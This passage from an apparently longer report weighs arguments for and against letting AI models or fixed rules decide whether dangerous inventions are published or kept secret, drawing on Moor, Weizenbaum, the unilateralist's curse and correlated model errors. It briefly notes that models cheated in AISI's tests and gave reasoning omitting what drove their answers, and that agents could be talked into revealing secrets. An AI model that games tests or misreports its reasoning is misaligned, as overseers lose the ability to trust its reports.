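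Wiener wanted people to use machines. For translating documents between governments, where a small error could have serious results, he proposed that an expert linguist teach the machine and check its work. But he warned that machines would not let us "rest from thinking".

### Who sets the priorities?

The philosopher James Moor was willing to hand over much more. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he separates the ability to make a decision from the power to make it, which comes from having authority. We can test a computer's ability as we would a person's. Whether to give it the power depends on whether that would serve our goals better than leaving the decision to people.

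Moor rejects three simple limits on what computers may decide. They would stop computers from making decisions that people want to make, that people make more competently, or that people cannot override. He finds exceptions to each. For example, if computers drove cars much more safely than people did, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, it would be better not to let them.

Moor keeps one prohibition, which is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. We use these goals to judge every other decision, so we would have no standard left for judging a computer that had changed them. His examples of basic values include reducing suffering and searching for truth, which often conflict in decisions about dangerous inventions. Under his rule, a computer could estimate how likely a paper was to lead to an attack, but people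 would have to decide how much scientific progress to give up for how much safety.

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that we cannot keep computers from choosing values, because values are intertwined with computer decision-making. An example from Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, shows how. A bank may want its lending software to rule out risky borrowers even if it also turns away some safe ones. The software appears only to predict who will repay, but its cut-off depends on a choice about whose losses matter more.

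Suppose a legislature tries to follow Moor's rule for dangerous inventions. It decides that expected harm from misuse should count one and a half times as much as an equal benefit to science, and leaves the remaining judgments to software. An invention with $50 million in benefits and $40 million in expected harm is then restricted, because the harm counts as $60 million. But to estimate the benefits, the software must put a value on a treatment that reaches patients two years sooner, and on a discovery that is interesting but has no known use. If it valued the discovery at $15 million more, the total benefit would be $65 million and it would release the invention. The software's smaller value judgments can therefore reverse the effect of the priority the legislature set.

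If Johnson is right, Moor's rule seems to forbid either nearly every decision worth delegating or none at all. A defender of Moor could reply that the difference is one of degree. People can set the main priorities, look for the smaller value judgements inside a system and correct the ones they reject. They already do this with human subordinates, since a patent screener who reads the list of sensitive technologies strictly is also making a value judgement. This reply seems adequate for routine cases, where reasonable changes to the smaller value judgements would not alter the outcome. It works less well for the close cases that people argue about.

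Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, similarly distinguishes original decisions, which set a standard, from derivative decisions, which apply one. A hospital makes an original decision when it writes rules for the queue in its emergency department, and a nurse who follows them makes derivative ones. Alrawashdeh would let computers make only derivative decisions, but accepts that many decisions are a mixture of the two. Decisions about the most worrying inventions are often mixed in this way. No existing rule fitted the mousepox paper, for example, so its editors had to set a standard while applying it.

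Moor's prohibition would apply to any machine, however capable, because it is based on whose goals the machine is supposed to serve. But it covers only the part of the decision that sets priorities, and Johnson's reply makes that part hard to separate from the rest.

### Whether the reasons are good enough

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, objected to delegation more broadly. In a passage from *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that Today in Science History reproduces, he argues that a computer's intelligence, however great, will always be alien to human problems. Moor quotes him as allowing that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in courts or psychiatry, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Weizenbaum reasons that decisions about people should rest on grounds that come from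 living a human life, which a computer does not do, so a correct answer reached in some other way would not be good enough.

Moor answers that an outsider can be competent. A foreign doctor may treat an isolated tribe better than any of its members could, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at treating infections. He also finds the word "bases" ambiguous. If it means the computer's inner workings, he replies that we trust other people without knowing much about theirs. If it means the reasons the computer gives, we can read and judge them.

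How much the reasons matter depends on the kind of decision. Some decisions have clear standards, as when a gambler picks horses. A record of winners proves the gambler's skill without any explanation. Others have fuzzy standards, as when a professor grades essays. There is no agreed list of correct grades, so we judge the professor largely by the reasons for the grades. Moor's example of a computer that could pass this kind of test was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It applied more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

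Decisions about dangerous inventions have very fuzzy standards, because events seldom show whether a decision was right. By Moor's test, we would therefore have to judge a system mostly by its reasons. MYCIN explained its advice by showing the rules that had produced it. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, and they may leave out what led to its answer, as the reasoning of models that cheated in AISI's tests often did. Such omissions matter less if an editor can check the reason independently. If a model recommends publishing a method because three earlier papers already contain it, the editor can look them up, but the editor has no such way to check a general impression that the risk is low.

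Somebody also has to apply Moor's test. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed a chatbot's moral advice just as readily when it gave no reasons. The same happened when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral advisor instead of a chatbot. They suggest that people facing a dilemma take advice because it is an easy way to escape the dilemma. An editor who does this might approve a badly argued recommendation as quickly as a well-argued one.

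Weizenbaum could also say that Moor has answered a different question. The University of St Andrews' lecture notes on his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, stress that he was attacking some uses of AI and did not deny that AI was possible. He objected to what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", roughly the habit of treating every question as one about means. He told a story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they suggested widespread use of landmines instead.

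An office that discussed inventions only in terms of probabilities, benefits and harms might make the same mistake, and forget that it could object to a project as wrong in itself. Wiener's refusal to help the missile designers was an objection of this kind. But the scientists in the story made their mistake without a computer, and developers can train a language model to raise moral objections. Weizenbaum meant his claim to cover every computer that anyone could ever build, and Moor seems right that nobody can know in advance whether it holds for all of them. The claim is more convincing about current systems, because we often cannot tell whether the reasons they give are the ones that produced their decisions.

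### Knowing what suffering is

Alrawashdeh argues more specifically that computers lack the consciousness and feeling needed to grasp moral reasons, and that a being must grasp moral reasons to be morally responsible. On this view, we know that torture is wrong partly because we have felt pain. A computer could store the information that a nerve agent causes a terrible death without understanding why that is bad. Alrawashdeh concludes that computers should not make original decisions, because these should go only to those who can be responsible for them. Susienka cites Purves and colleagues (2015), who reached a similar view about autonomous weapons. They list several abilities that moral judgement might require, including moral imagination, and hold that machines cannot have them even in principle.

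A critic could reply that people also judge harms they have never experienced. Smallpox stopped circulating in the 1970s, so few scientists who now review research on related viruses have ever seen a patient with it. They rely on descriptions, as a machine would. Alrawashdeh's supporters might answer that these scientists have at least been ill and afraid, and can imagine something worse. That is true, but it is unclear how much this experience improves their decisions. If it helps them notice harms that a machine overlooks, comparing the two on the same cases should show this.

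Alrawashdeh's argument does not depend on that comparison, however, because it does not assume that computers will make worse decisions. The argument is that people who suffer serious harm can be helped by facing the person responsible and saying that they have been wronged. If a computer made the decision, accusing it would make no more sense than accusing a heart attack of violating somebody's rights. A later section discusses whether the victims could blame anyone else, such as the developers.

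By its own terms, this objection would not apply to a machine that was conscious, felt pleasure and pain, and had emotions. Alrawashdeh allows for that exception but doubts that computers will ever be moral agents. The objection therefore applies to present machines if they feel nothing, and to future ones as long as that remains true.

### What people at risk are owed

Susienka argues that some people are owed a human decision even if an AI would always decide exactly as human experts do. She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, respect requires somebody to appreciate what this means for that person and to accept the decision as their own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. An AI cannot do this, and an official who merely reports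 an AI's output has not done it either, so delegating such a decision disrespects the person it concerns.

Susienka's main examples are judges and doctors, whose roles give them duties to particular people. Her argument is harder to apply to a paper about a virus. Nobody knows who would die if someone misused the paper, so an editor cannot consider what the decision means for each victim. Susienka objects that an AI treats a person as a data point and judges them by statistics about others. But any decision about the victims of a future attack has to rely on statistics, even if a compassionate human makes it.

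Her argument fits the inventor better. An engineer whose work a government forbids anyone to discuss is an identifiable person with a case to make, like a defendant in court. If there is a right to a human decision, it may therefore protect inventors from secrecy more clearly than it protects the public from disclosure. Susienka also includes the duties that citizens owe one another, which would extend some of this respect to strangers. An official could honour those duties by seriously considering the people at risk as a group, though this would recognise each person less fully than a judge can recognise a defendant.

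Employing a human does not guarantee even that much. A patent screener who spends two minutes on an application hardly bears the moral weight of the decision, and an inventor who never learns why an agency wanted secrecy receives little recognition. People at risk might also care more about safety than about either of these. If a thoughtful committee would let four dangerous papers through in ten years and a program would let through one, many people would choose the program. Susienka accepts that such compromises may sometimes be the best option, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge. She wants the public to debate which decisions should stay with humans.

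Susienka's objection is broader than Alrawashdeh's. She doubts that AI will become capable of bearing moral weight, but even if it did, she would still question whether people should pass their duties to an agent that does not have the same relationships and obligations. A conscious machine would meet Alrawashdeh's objection, but it would fully meet Susienka's only if it also belonged to human society in roughly the way people do.

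### Judgement that goes unused

Susienka also thinks that delegation harms the people who delegate. When judges apply a law to a particular person, they have to face its effects, and this keeps open the question of whether the law is good. If software applied it, fewer people would have a reason to ask. Danaher, who defends some delegation, has a similar worry. Citing the philosopher Shannon Vallor, he warns that our moral "muscles" may atrophy if we delegate too readily. Ess (2025), in *In Honor of James Moor*, approaches current debates about AI through *phronesis*, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom, which he describes as ethical judgement that corrects itself.

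According to this argument, people develop moral judgement by using it, and delegation takes away their practice. They need this judgement to choose a system's goals, assess its reasons and take over when something unfamiliar appears, so they should continue to make some of the decisions themselves. The State Department's software, for example, learned from human reviewers' decisions about cables. If the reviewers had lost the ability to judge a cable, nobody could have supplied those decisions or noticed when some reviewers misread the guidance.

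The fear that delegating decisions weakens people's moral judgement rests more on theory than on measurement. Hüholt and Szech's participants delegated more often when they found the decision difficult. In the second study, 41.0% of those who rated it very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8% of those who rated it very easy. If editors behaved the same way, they would lose practice mainly on hard cases, where they need it most. But the experiment did not follow people over time, so it cannot show that their judgement got worse.

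Societies could also change without any individual losing the skill. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a model in which people choose AI agents to deal with one another on their behalf. Nobody's moral preferences change during these dealings, but the agents change which preferences benefit the people who hold them. Over time, this changes how common each preference is. If something similar happened among research groups, careful groups might become rarer even though no scientist had become less careful.

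Reviewers may not have much skill to lose. On average, each of the patent office's screeners finds less than one private invention a year that ends in a secrecy order. They seldom learn whether a decision was right, so it is hard for them to correct their judgement. The work therefore trains them poorly, with or without software. An office could train reviewers better by asking them to judge a sample of cases before they see the program's answer. The sample could include old cases, such as the mousepox paper, whose consequences are now better known.

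More accurate machines would make the loss of skill worse, because people would rely on them more and correct them less often. The argument therefore applies however accurate the machine is, but it limits how many decisions people delegate without ruling out any particular one. A journal with 100 doubtful papers a year could let software decide 90 of them if deciding the other ten kept its editors in practice, though nobody yet knows whether ten would be enough.

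## Why might a machine or a fixed rule decide better?

The arguments for machines and fixed rules mostly start from the practical difficulties people face in deciding whether to share dangerous inventions. Several people may be able to release the same invention, reviewers may have more cases than they can read, and anyone who reads a secret might leak it. The objections in the previous section mostly compare a machine with a thoughtful person who has enough time and decides for everyone, but such a person is rarely available.

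### Ten laboratories with the same secret

When Joliot published in 1939, he defeated a plan for silence that other physicists had accepted. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this can happen even when everyone means well. In their model, an action such as publishing has a true value for the public, and each person who could take it estimates that value with some random error. If the true value is negative, a person publishes wrongly whenever the error is large enough to make it look positive. Call the probability of that mistake p. If N people can publish and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

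1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten laboratories have found the same dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. This is true even if no laboratory is reckless or biased, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic of the ten estimates, which is usually too high.

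The curse also applies in reverse when any member of a group can block a release, because the outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate. For example, the US patent office must impose secrecy if a single agency recommends it. The table compares several ways for the ten laboratories to decide, assuming that each also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial invention harmful.

| How the ten decide | Chance of publishing a harmful invention | Chance of withholding a beneficial one |
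|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish | 65% | almost zero |
| All ten must agree to publish | almost zero | 65% |
| At least six must agree to publish | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| One laboratory decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| All follow one AI model that errs 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. One of their examples is letting the tallest person able to act decide for everyone. The tallest scientist is no wiser than the others, but this rule would still cut the risk from 65% to 10%. An AI model no more accurate than the laboratories would reduce the risk by the same amount. The improvement comes from making one decision instead of ten, so it is a reason to use a shared procedure but not a reason to prefer a machine.

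A vote among people does much better than either, because six laboratories would have to make the same mistake at once. But that depends on their errors being independent. If half of each laboratory's mistakes came from a common source, such as a misleading paper they had all read, the majority would be wrong about 5% of the time. An AI model that erred less often than that, say 1% of the time, would then be the better judge.

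Laboratories that had never heard of one another could also run the same program and get the same answer. To hold a vote, they would have to know about one another and discuss the secret, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing the information may be the act in dispute. A simple rule of caution could achieve much of this without AI. The more people who could act, the higher the estimated value each should require before acting. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids for a similar reason, because the winner is probably the person who overestimated most. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true values of actions and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of one unit. A person who alone could act should do so if the estimated value is above zero. One of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and one of four for an estimate above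 1. However, inventors seldom know how many others have made the same discovery.

An author can also bring about the unilateralist's curse by trying one journal after another. In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his colleagues in Canada built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered for about $100,000. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reported that two leading journals rejected their paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the curse. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so these rejections may not have been about safety. But if each of three journals had a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous paper, an author who tried them all would succeed 27% of the time. One program that every journal used would prevent this, but so would a confidential register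 of papers journals had refused on safety grounds.

Some critics doubt that we should want to lift the unilateralist's curse. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, defends such independent action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. The example still matters for delegation because a person who loses a vote can defy it, at some personal risk. Software that controlled every route to publication would remove that option, and would stop someone like Ellsberg as reliably as it stopped a careless laboratory.

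### Do three models give three opinions?

An office could try to combine the two approaches by asking AI models from several companies and following the majority. This would help only if the models made different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. Spiro puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

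By a standard formula, averaging n opinions whose errors have a correlation of r is worth as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise this above 1.3. Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

These figures probably make the models look more alike than they are. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. The human figures also come from another study, whose questions may have been easier. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* similarly warns that two models may agree more than expected simply because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong.

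*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among them at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore give an office fewer independent opinions, although they make fewer mistakes.

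Adding people to the panel should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Spiro found that even before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters made errors in much the same pattern across subjects as the models. This suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data, but the evidence is weak because the comparison covered only five subject areas.

### More reports than readers

Software security already shows what happens when AI makes discoveries faster than people can assess them. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) writes that with AI it takes almost no effort to report a suspected flaw, and that both real and false reports have risen about tenfold. The people who sort these reports designed their queues to miss nothing, and the queues are now breaking down. Ellis says hiring more sorters would not fix this.

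Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the early AI reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that had not happened. In February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. Later reports were much better, but they did not reduce the workload, because each one takes hours or days to assess and good ones take longer than bad ones.

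Suppose a team can read 1,000 reports a year and used to receive that many, 100 of which described real flaws. AI then increases both the real and the false reports tenfold. If the team reads 1,000 of the 10,000 at random, it finds about 100 of the 1,000 real flaws. Now suppose a program flags 80% of the real reports and 10% of the false ones, or 1,700 in all. If the team reads 1,000 of the flagged reports at random, it finds about 470 real flaws. Missing one real flaw in five, as the program does, would be poor work for an expert, but the team doesn't have time to read every report and would miss more flaws without the program.

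This is a good argument for letting software sort cases, but not for letting it make the final decision. To justify that, supporters need an argument about speed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Keeping the details secret while the maker writes a fix therefore gains less time than it used to. If attackers need two days and the reviewers' queue is a month long, the reviewers will decide too late to prevent an attack.

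Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) replies in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed cannot override the need for a process that depends on people and trust. This is most convincing when rival companies must all keep a flaw secret until a shared fix is ready, since each has to trust the others, and less so when one maker can repair the flaw alone.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, draws a different conclusion from the same flood of reports. He thinks confidentiality matters much less now that attackers can ask their own AI models to find the same flaws. In the terms of the rule for sharing, p0 has risen close to p1. Judging each disclosure carefully then has little benefit, and the team should spend its time checking which flaws are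 real and fixing them.

The same reasoning does not yet apply to biology. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall judged in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* (2017) that building such a virus was technically difficult and would remain so after publication. As long as laboratory skill is scarce, fewer dangerous results will appear and fewer people will be able to repeat them, so human review is more manageable and more useful.

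However, when there are more cases than people can review, requiring human review does not ensure that a human decides, because unread cases still get an outcome. For example, if an inventor may file abroad once the patent office has been silent for a set period, the inventor gets permission because time has passed, whatever the invention is.

### Treating like cases alike

People who judge the same invention often disagree. DiEuliis and colleagues thought the difficulty of making horsepox would limit its misuse, while other biosecurity specialists feared that the work had brought the return of smallpox closer. The American advisory board also divided over Fouchier's bird flu paper. The decision may therefore depend on who reviews the case. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and so can a program if its operators remove the randomness from its answers and keep the same version.

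This kind of fairness can be shallow. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Suppose two programs are both right about 95% of inventions but wrong about different ones. An office using either one would hold all inventors to the same standard, but some would lose only because the office had not chosen the other.

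Consistency can also do harm when many institutions adopt the same system. The same paper summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) finding that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution and still leave society worse off than if they had all made their own, less consistent judgements. Kim and colleagues simulated this for hiring. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants by lottery, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates, so not all of the difference reflects mistakes.

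If journals used similar models and one wrongly refused a harmless paper, the others probably would too. If the paper were dangerous, the public would want them all to refuse it. This is the same trade-off as in the table of ten laboratories, since a shared decision removes the author's second chance in both cases.

Consistent mistakes are at least easier to correct. If a program always overlooks a certain kind of poison, engineers who discover this can fix the program for every future case. An office whose reviewers each overlook something different has to retrain them one at a time, and may never learn what they missed. The danger is that someone who wants to publish a poison discovers the program's mistake before the engineers do.

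### Judging a secret without learning it

Reviewers normally have to learn a secret before they can judge it. If each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, there is about an 18% chance that someone on a panel of 20 will. Economists call a commercial version of this problem Arrow's disclosure paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. A buyer will not pay for an idea without knowing what it is. Once the inventor has explained it, the buyer no longer needs to pay, so the inventor may tell nobody.

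*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution whose name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement). The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain, with the investor's agent limited to a fixed budget. If both accept a price, the system releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. Otherwise, it deletes the whole exchange.

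In the model, the two sides split the gain from the deal equally. For example, suppose an invention is worth $4 million if the inventor develops it alone and $10 million with the investor's help. The deal adds $6 million, so the investor pays the inventor $7 million and each side ends up $3 million better off. Without the sealed system, the investor could take the idea without paying, so the inventor would keep it secret and make only $4 million.

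A public body could adapt this to dangerous inventions by having a sealed program read the full invention, report only whether to publish or restrict it, and then erase everything else. A human committee could not offer the same protection, because its members would remember what they read.

A program that inspects the whole invention inside a sealed machine might detect dangers that a zero-knowledge proof, like the one Google published for its quantum design, could miss. Stephenson and colleagues explain that proof of selected facts can mislead. A buyer who receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds using little petrol may expect a forklift and get an elephant. A safety reviewer would have the same problem, since nobody can ask for proof that an invention lacks a danger they have not thought of.

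*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a 2018 paper by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, proposes a narrower form of confidential screening that uses one-way encryption to check orders for synthetic DNA. The encryption scrambles a sequence so that nobody can practically recover it, but identical sequences scrambled in the same way still match. A company could therefore compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences without reading either. This check is a fixed rule, and it suits known dangers better than new ones.

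The sealed system has to be secure, and Stephenson and colleagues admit that real hardware has weaknesses. They suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to conspire to steal it. If each has a probability p of being caught, the chance that all of them escape detection is q = (1 − p)^k. With a penalty of C, stealing does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

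k × C × (1 − q) / q

With three providers, a penalty of $10 million and an even chance of catching each one, q is one in eight and the limit is $210 million. That may be enough for an ordinary commercial secret, but a hostile government might value a weapon at billions of dollars and not fear a fine. The formula also counts only the thieves' gain, and a stolen virus could cost the public far more than anybody would pay for it.

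For secrets above the limit, Stephenson and colleagues would have the inventor reveal only a part. That can be enough for an investor to make a useful deal, but a safety reviewer can't judge whether the invention is safe, because the missing part may be what makes it dangerous.

Mistakes by the agents are also easier to contain in a sale. The budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low. Nothing similar limits the damage from wrongly publishing a virus. To prevent this, the office could let the program only restrict an invention or refer it to a person, but then somebody would have to learn the secret after all.

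Agents may not behave as the theory assumes, either. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten AI models the role of an inventor's agent and scored how much they revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The models averaged 0.30 when told that their environment was not secure and 0.45 when told that it was. A technical check that appeared to confirm it was secure raised the average only to 0.47, and three models became more guarded. When the check failed, all ten revealed less than when they had only the assurance, and the average fell to 0.09. The models reacted sensibly to signs of danger but had no reliable way to recognise safety, and a thief could get some of them to reveal more just by claiming that the environment was secure. An office could avoid this problem by having the inventor load the complete file, so that no agent chooses what to reveal.

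Two problems would remain even with perfect hardware and well-behaved agents. First, announcing a result can itself help rivals, as Gidney warned about Google's quantum design, so a verdict that an invention is too dangerous to publish could reveal something to outsiders who heard about it. Second, a program that erases its work leaves nothing to examine later. Bottazzi and Park could not have scored their agents in a real sealed system, because outsiders cannot see what happens inside. If a sealed reviewer cleared a paper that later helped a terrorist, investigators could not find out why it was cleared. The office could keep an encrypted record that only a court could open, but this would bring back some of the risk the system was meant to remove.

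### When every choice wrongs somebody

Danaher would sometimes prefer a machine even if it decided no better than a person. He thinks some choices are tragic because they leave a moral stain whatever one does. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If you learn that one of two conflicting beliefs is false, you drop it. But if you want to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, choosing Aruba does not make the wish for New York go away. Obligations are like wishes in this way, so a doctor who can save only one of two patients still feels an obligation to the other.

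Danaher describes three ways people cope with tragic choices. *Illusionism* means persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic. This keeps them cheerful and able to act, but it hides the truth. A committee could use the rule for sharing this way, by treating a small surplus of benefit over harm as proof that it had wronged nobody. *Delegation* means letting somebody else choose, as when two farmers who both claim a field ask an arbitrator to divide it. This settles the matter but may only move the distress to another person. *Responsibilisation* means making the choice and living with it. This is honest and develops character, but it exposes people to blame for failing to do what nobody could have done.

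Delegating a tragic choice to a machine spares everyone the distress of making it, but Danaher thinks we gain the full benefit only if we don't then blame whoever chose to use the machine. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees. He imagines hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget, and sees no reason why they should be less responsible for the result than if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can itself be blameless, and that nobody should have been blamed for the tragic choice in the first place.

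He accepts that companies might abuse this reasoning by calling a profitable decision tragic and hiding behind software. He would therefore require open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, and would consider insurance funds to compensate anyone the decision harms. The article made Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who reviewed it for Jotwell in 2022, question her assumptions, but she still expected to argue for closing gaps in accountability.

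What looks like a tragic choice over whether to withhold a cure that is also a weapon may be a failure to find another way. Horsepox may be an example. According to Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research*, the virus could be the basis of a smallpox vaccine that works better and has fewer side effects. But the method for building it might also help someone to build smallpox. The broadcaster KPBS (2018) quotes Seth Lederman, whose company Tonix was developing the vaccine, as saying that he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known that a natural sample was available. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one, and Evans had traced it in 2014.

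Other cases might offer no good option. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 patients a year, but any competent chemist could turn it into a nerve poison in one more step. Suppose also that nobody can design a safer version, and that selling the drug would reveal how to make it. An official would have to either withhold the drug and abandon innocent patients, or release it and expose strangers to murder. This seems tragic in Danaher's sense. The official would deserve sympathy for having to choose, but could still deserve blame for choosing carelessly, for instance by never asking chemists whether a safer version was possible. If a machine made the decision and nobody answered for it, nobody would be blamed for a bad outcome, whether it came from negligence or bad luck.

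There are also more direct ways to protect officials from unfair blame. A law could shield those who followed a careful procedure, and an insurance fund could pay victims whether a person or a machine made the decision. Neither would remove the guilt a conscientious official might feel, so Danaher's argument still has some merit. But few people make such decisions, and sparing them that guilt matters much less than even a slight change in the chance of a disaster.

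### The people behind the machine

Critics of all these arguments can say that a machine never really decides, because the people who wrote its rule or trained it have already done so. Someone who sets a single cut-off may settle 10,000 cases. Supporters of fixed rules can accept this and call it an advantage, because legislators who write a rule before they know whose invention it will affect cannot easily favour a friend or punish a rival. Danaher also mentions an argument from the debate over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which is that programming it forces people to spell out compromises between different ideas of fairness that judges make without stating them. Similarly, an office could publish how much weight it gives to deaths from misuse compared with deaths from a delayed treatment, and the public could object. This defence works well for a written rule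 or a simple scoring program. The critics' objection applies with more force to a large AI model, which has no single number of this kind to publish.

The earlier objection that past decisions are a poor guide to new kinds of danger is serious for lists and for software that imitates old decisions. It is weaker against the best current models, since a model that can break HAWK clearly does more than repeat recorded cases. But finding an attack is different from judging whether to publish it, and Stenberg's experience suggests that a system can be good at one without being good at the other. He finds AI excellent at finding software errors but still weak at understanding whether they matter for security.

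Finally, many of the inventions will be AI models or the work of AI models, and an AI judge may not be impartial about them. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge tended to overrate models that were less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so the overrating need not involve favouritism. Each judge also underrated models that were more accurate than itself, because it could not recognise a correct answer to a question it had got wrong. An AI judge of dangerous inventions might overlook whatever the inventing model had overlooked, and misunderstand the work of a more capable model.

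Choosing a judge from a different company would help, though accurate models often share mistakes across companies, and the judge's developer might be the inventor's competitor. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against answers already known to be correct. For dangerous inventions, the closest thing to known answers would be the verdicts of expert panels, so people would still have to judge some cases. The executives who now decide whether to release their companies' models are not impartial either, and their bias is harder to measure because nobody can give the same executive 1,000 test cases.

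## Can an institution be responsible for a decision that none of its members made?

The US biosecurity advisory board voted 12 to 6 for publishing Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, so the motion would still have passed, 11 to 7, if any one of the twelve had changed sides. If a terrorist had later used the paper, each of the twelve could have said that their vote made no difference. The board only gave advice, so its members could also have blamed the officials who accepted it, and the officials could have blamed the editors of *Science*.

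So many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group, but Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. A minister may never have heard of the case, and a group may include people who objected. He would instead ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and whether they did so willingly. Officials make excuses on both counts, such as "somebody else would have approved it" on the first and "I was only following orders" on the second.

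The board members' excuse about causation is weak. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, notes that if we hold people responsible only for the difference they made, a vote with a comfortable margin leaves nobody responsible. He suggests a test much like the one Porter and colleagues use. By that test, all twelve members in the majority helped to cause the outcome, because ten votes out of 18 make a majority and each of the twelve votes is a necessary part of some set of ten. But if all twelve weighed the evidence carefully, none of them was at fault.

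### The ferry and the stampede

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been extremely careless about safety, but nobody was held legally responsible in proportion to the deaths. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the case to argue that we should be able to hold such a company itself responsible, in addition to the people who work for it.

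List, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) with Pettit, agrees but warns that our dislike of having nobody to blame does not show that the company is to blame. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that hurts people even though the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved reasonably. Nobody is responsible for it, and blaming "the crowd" would be silly. Anyone who blames an institution therefore has to show that it is the kind of thing that can be responsible.

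List and Pettit begin by defining an agent as something that has a picture of how things are, has goals, and acts on those goals in light of that picture. A thermostat just about qualifies. Companies and states do too, and economists routinely explain a company's behaviour by what it wants and what it believes about its market. List argues that if our best explanations have to treat an organisation as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it really is one.

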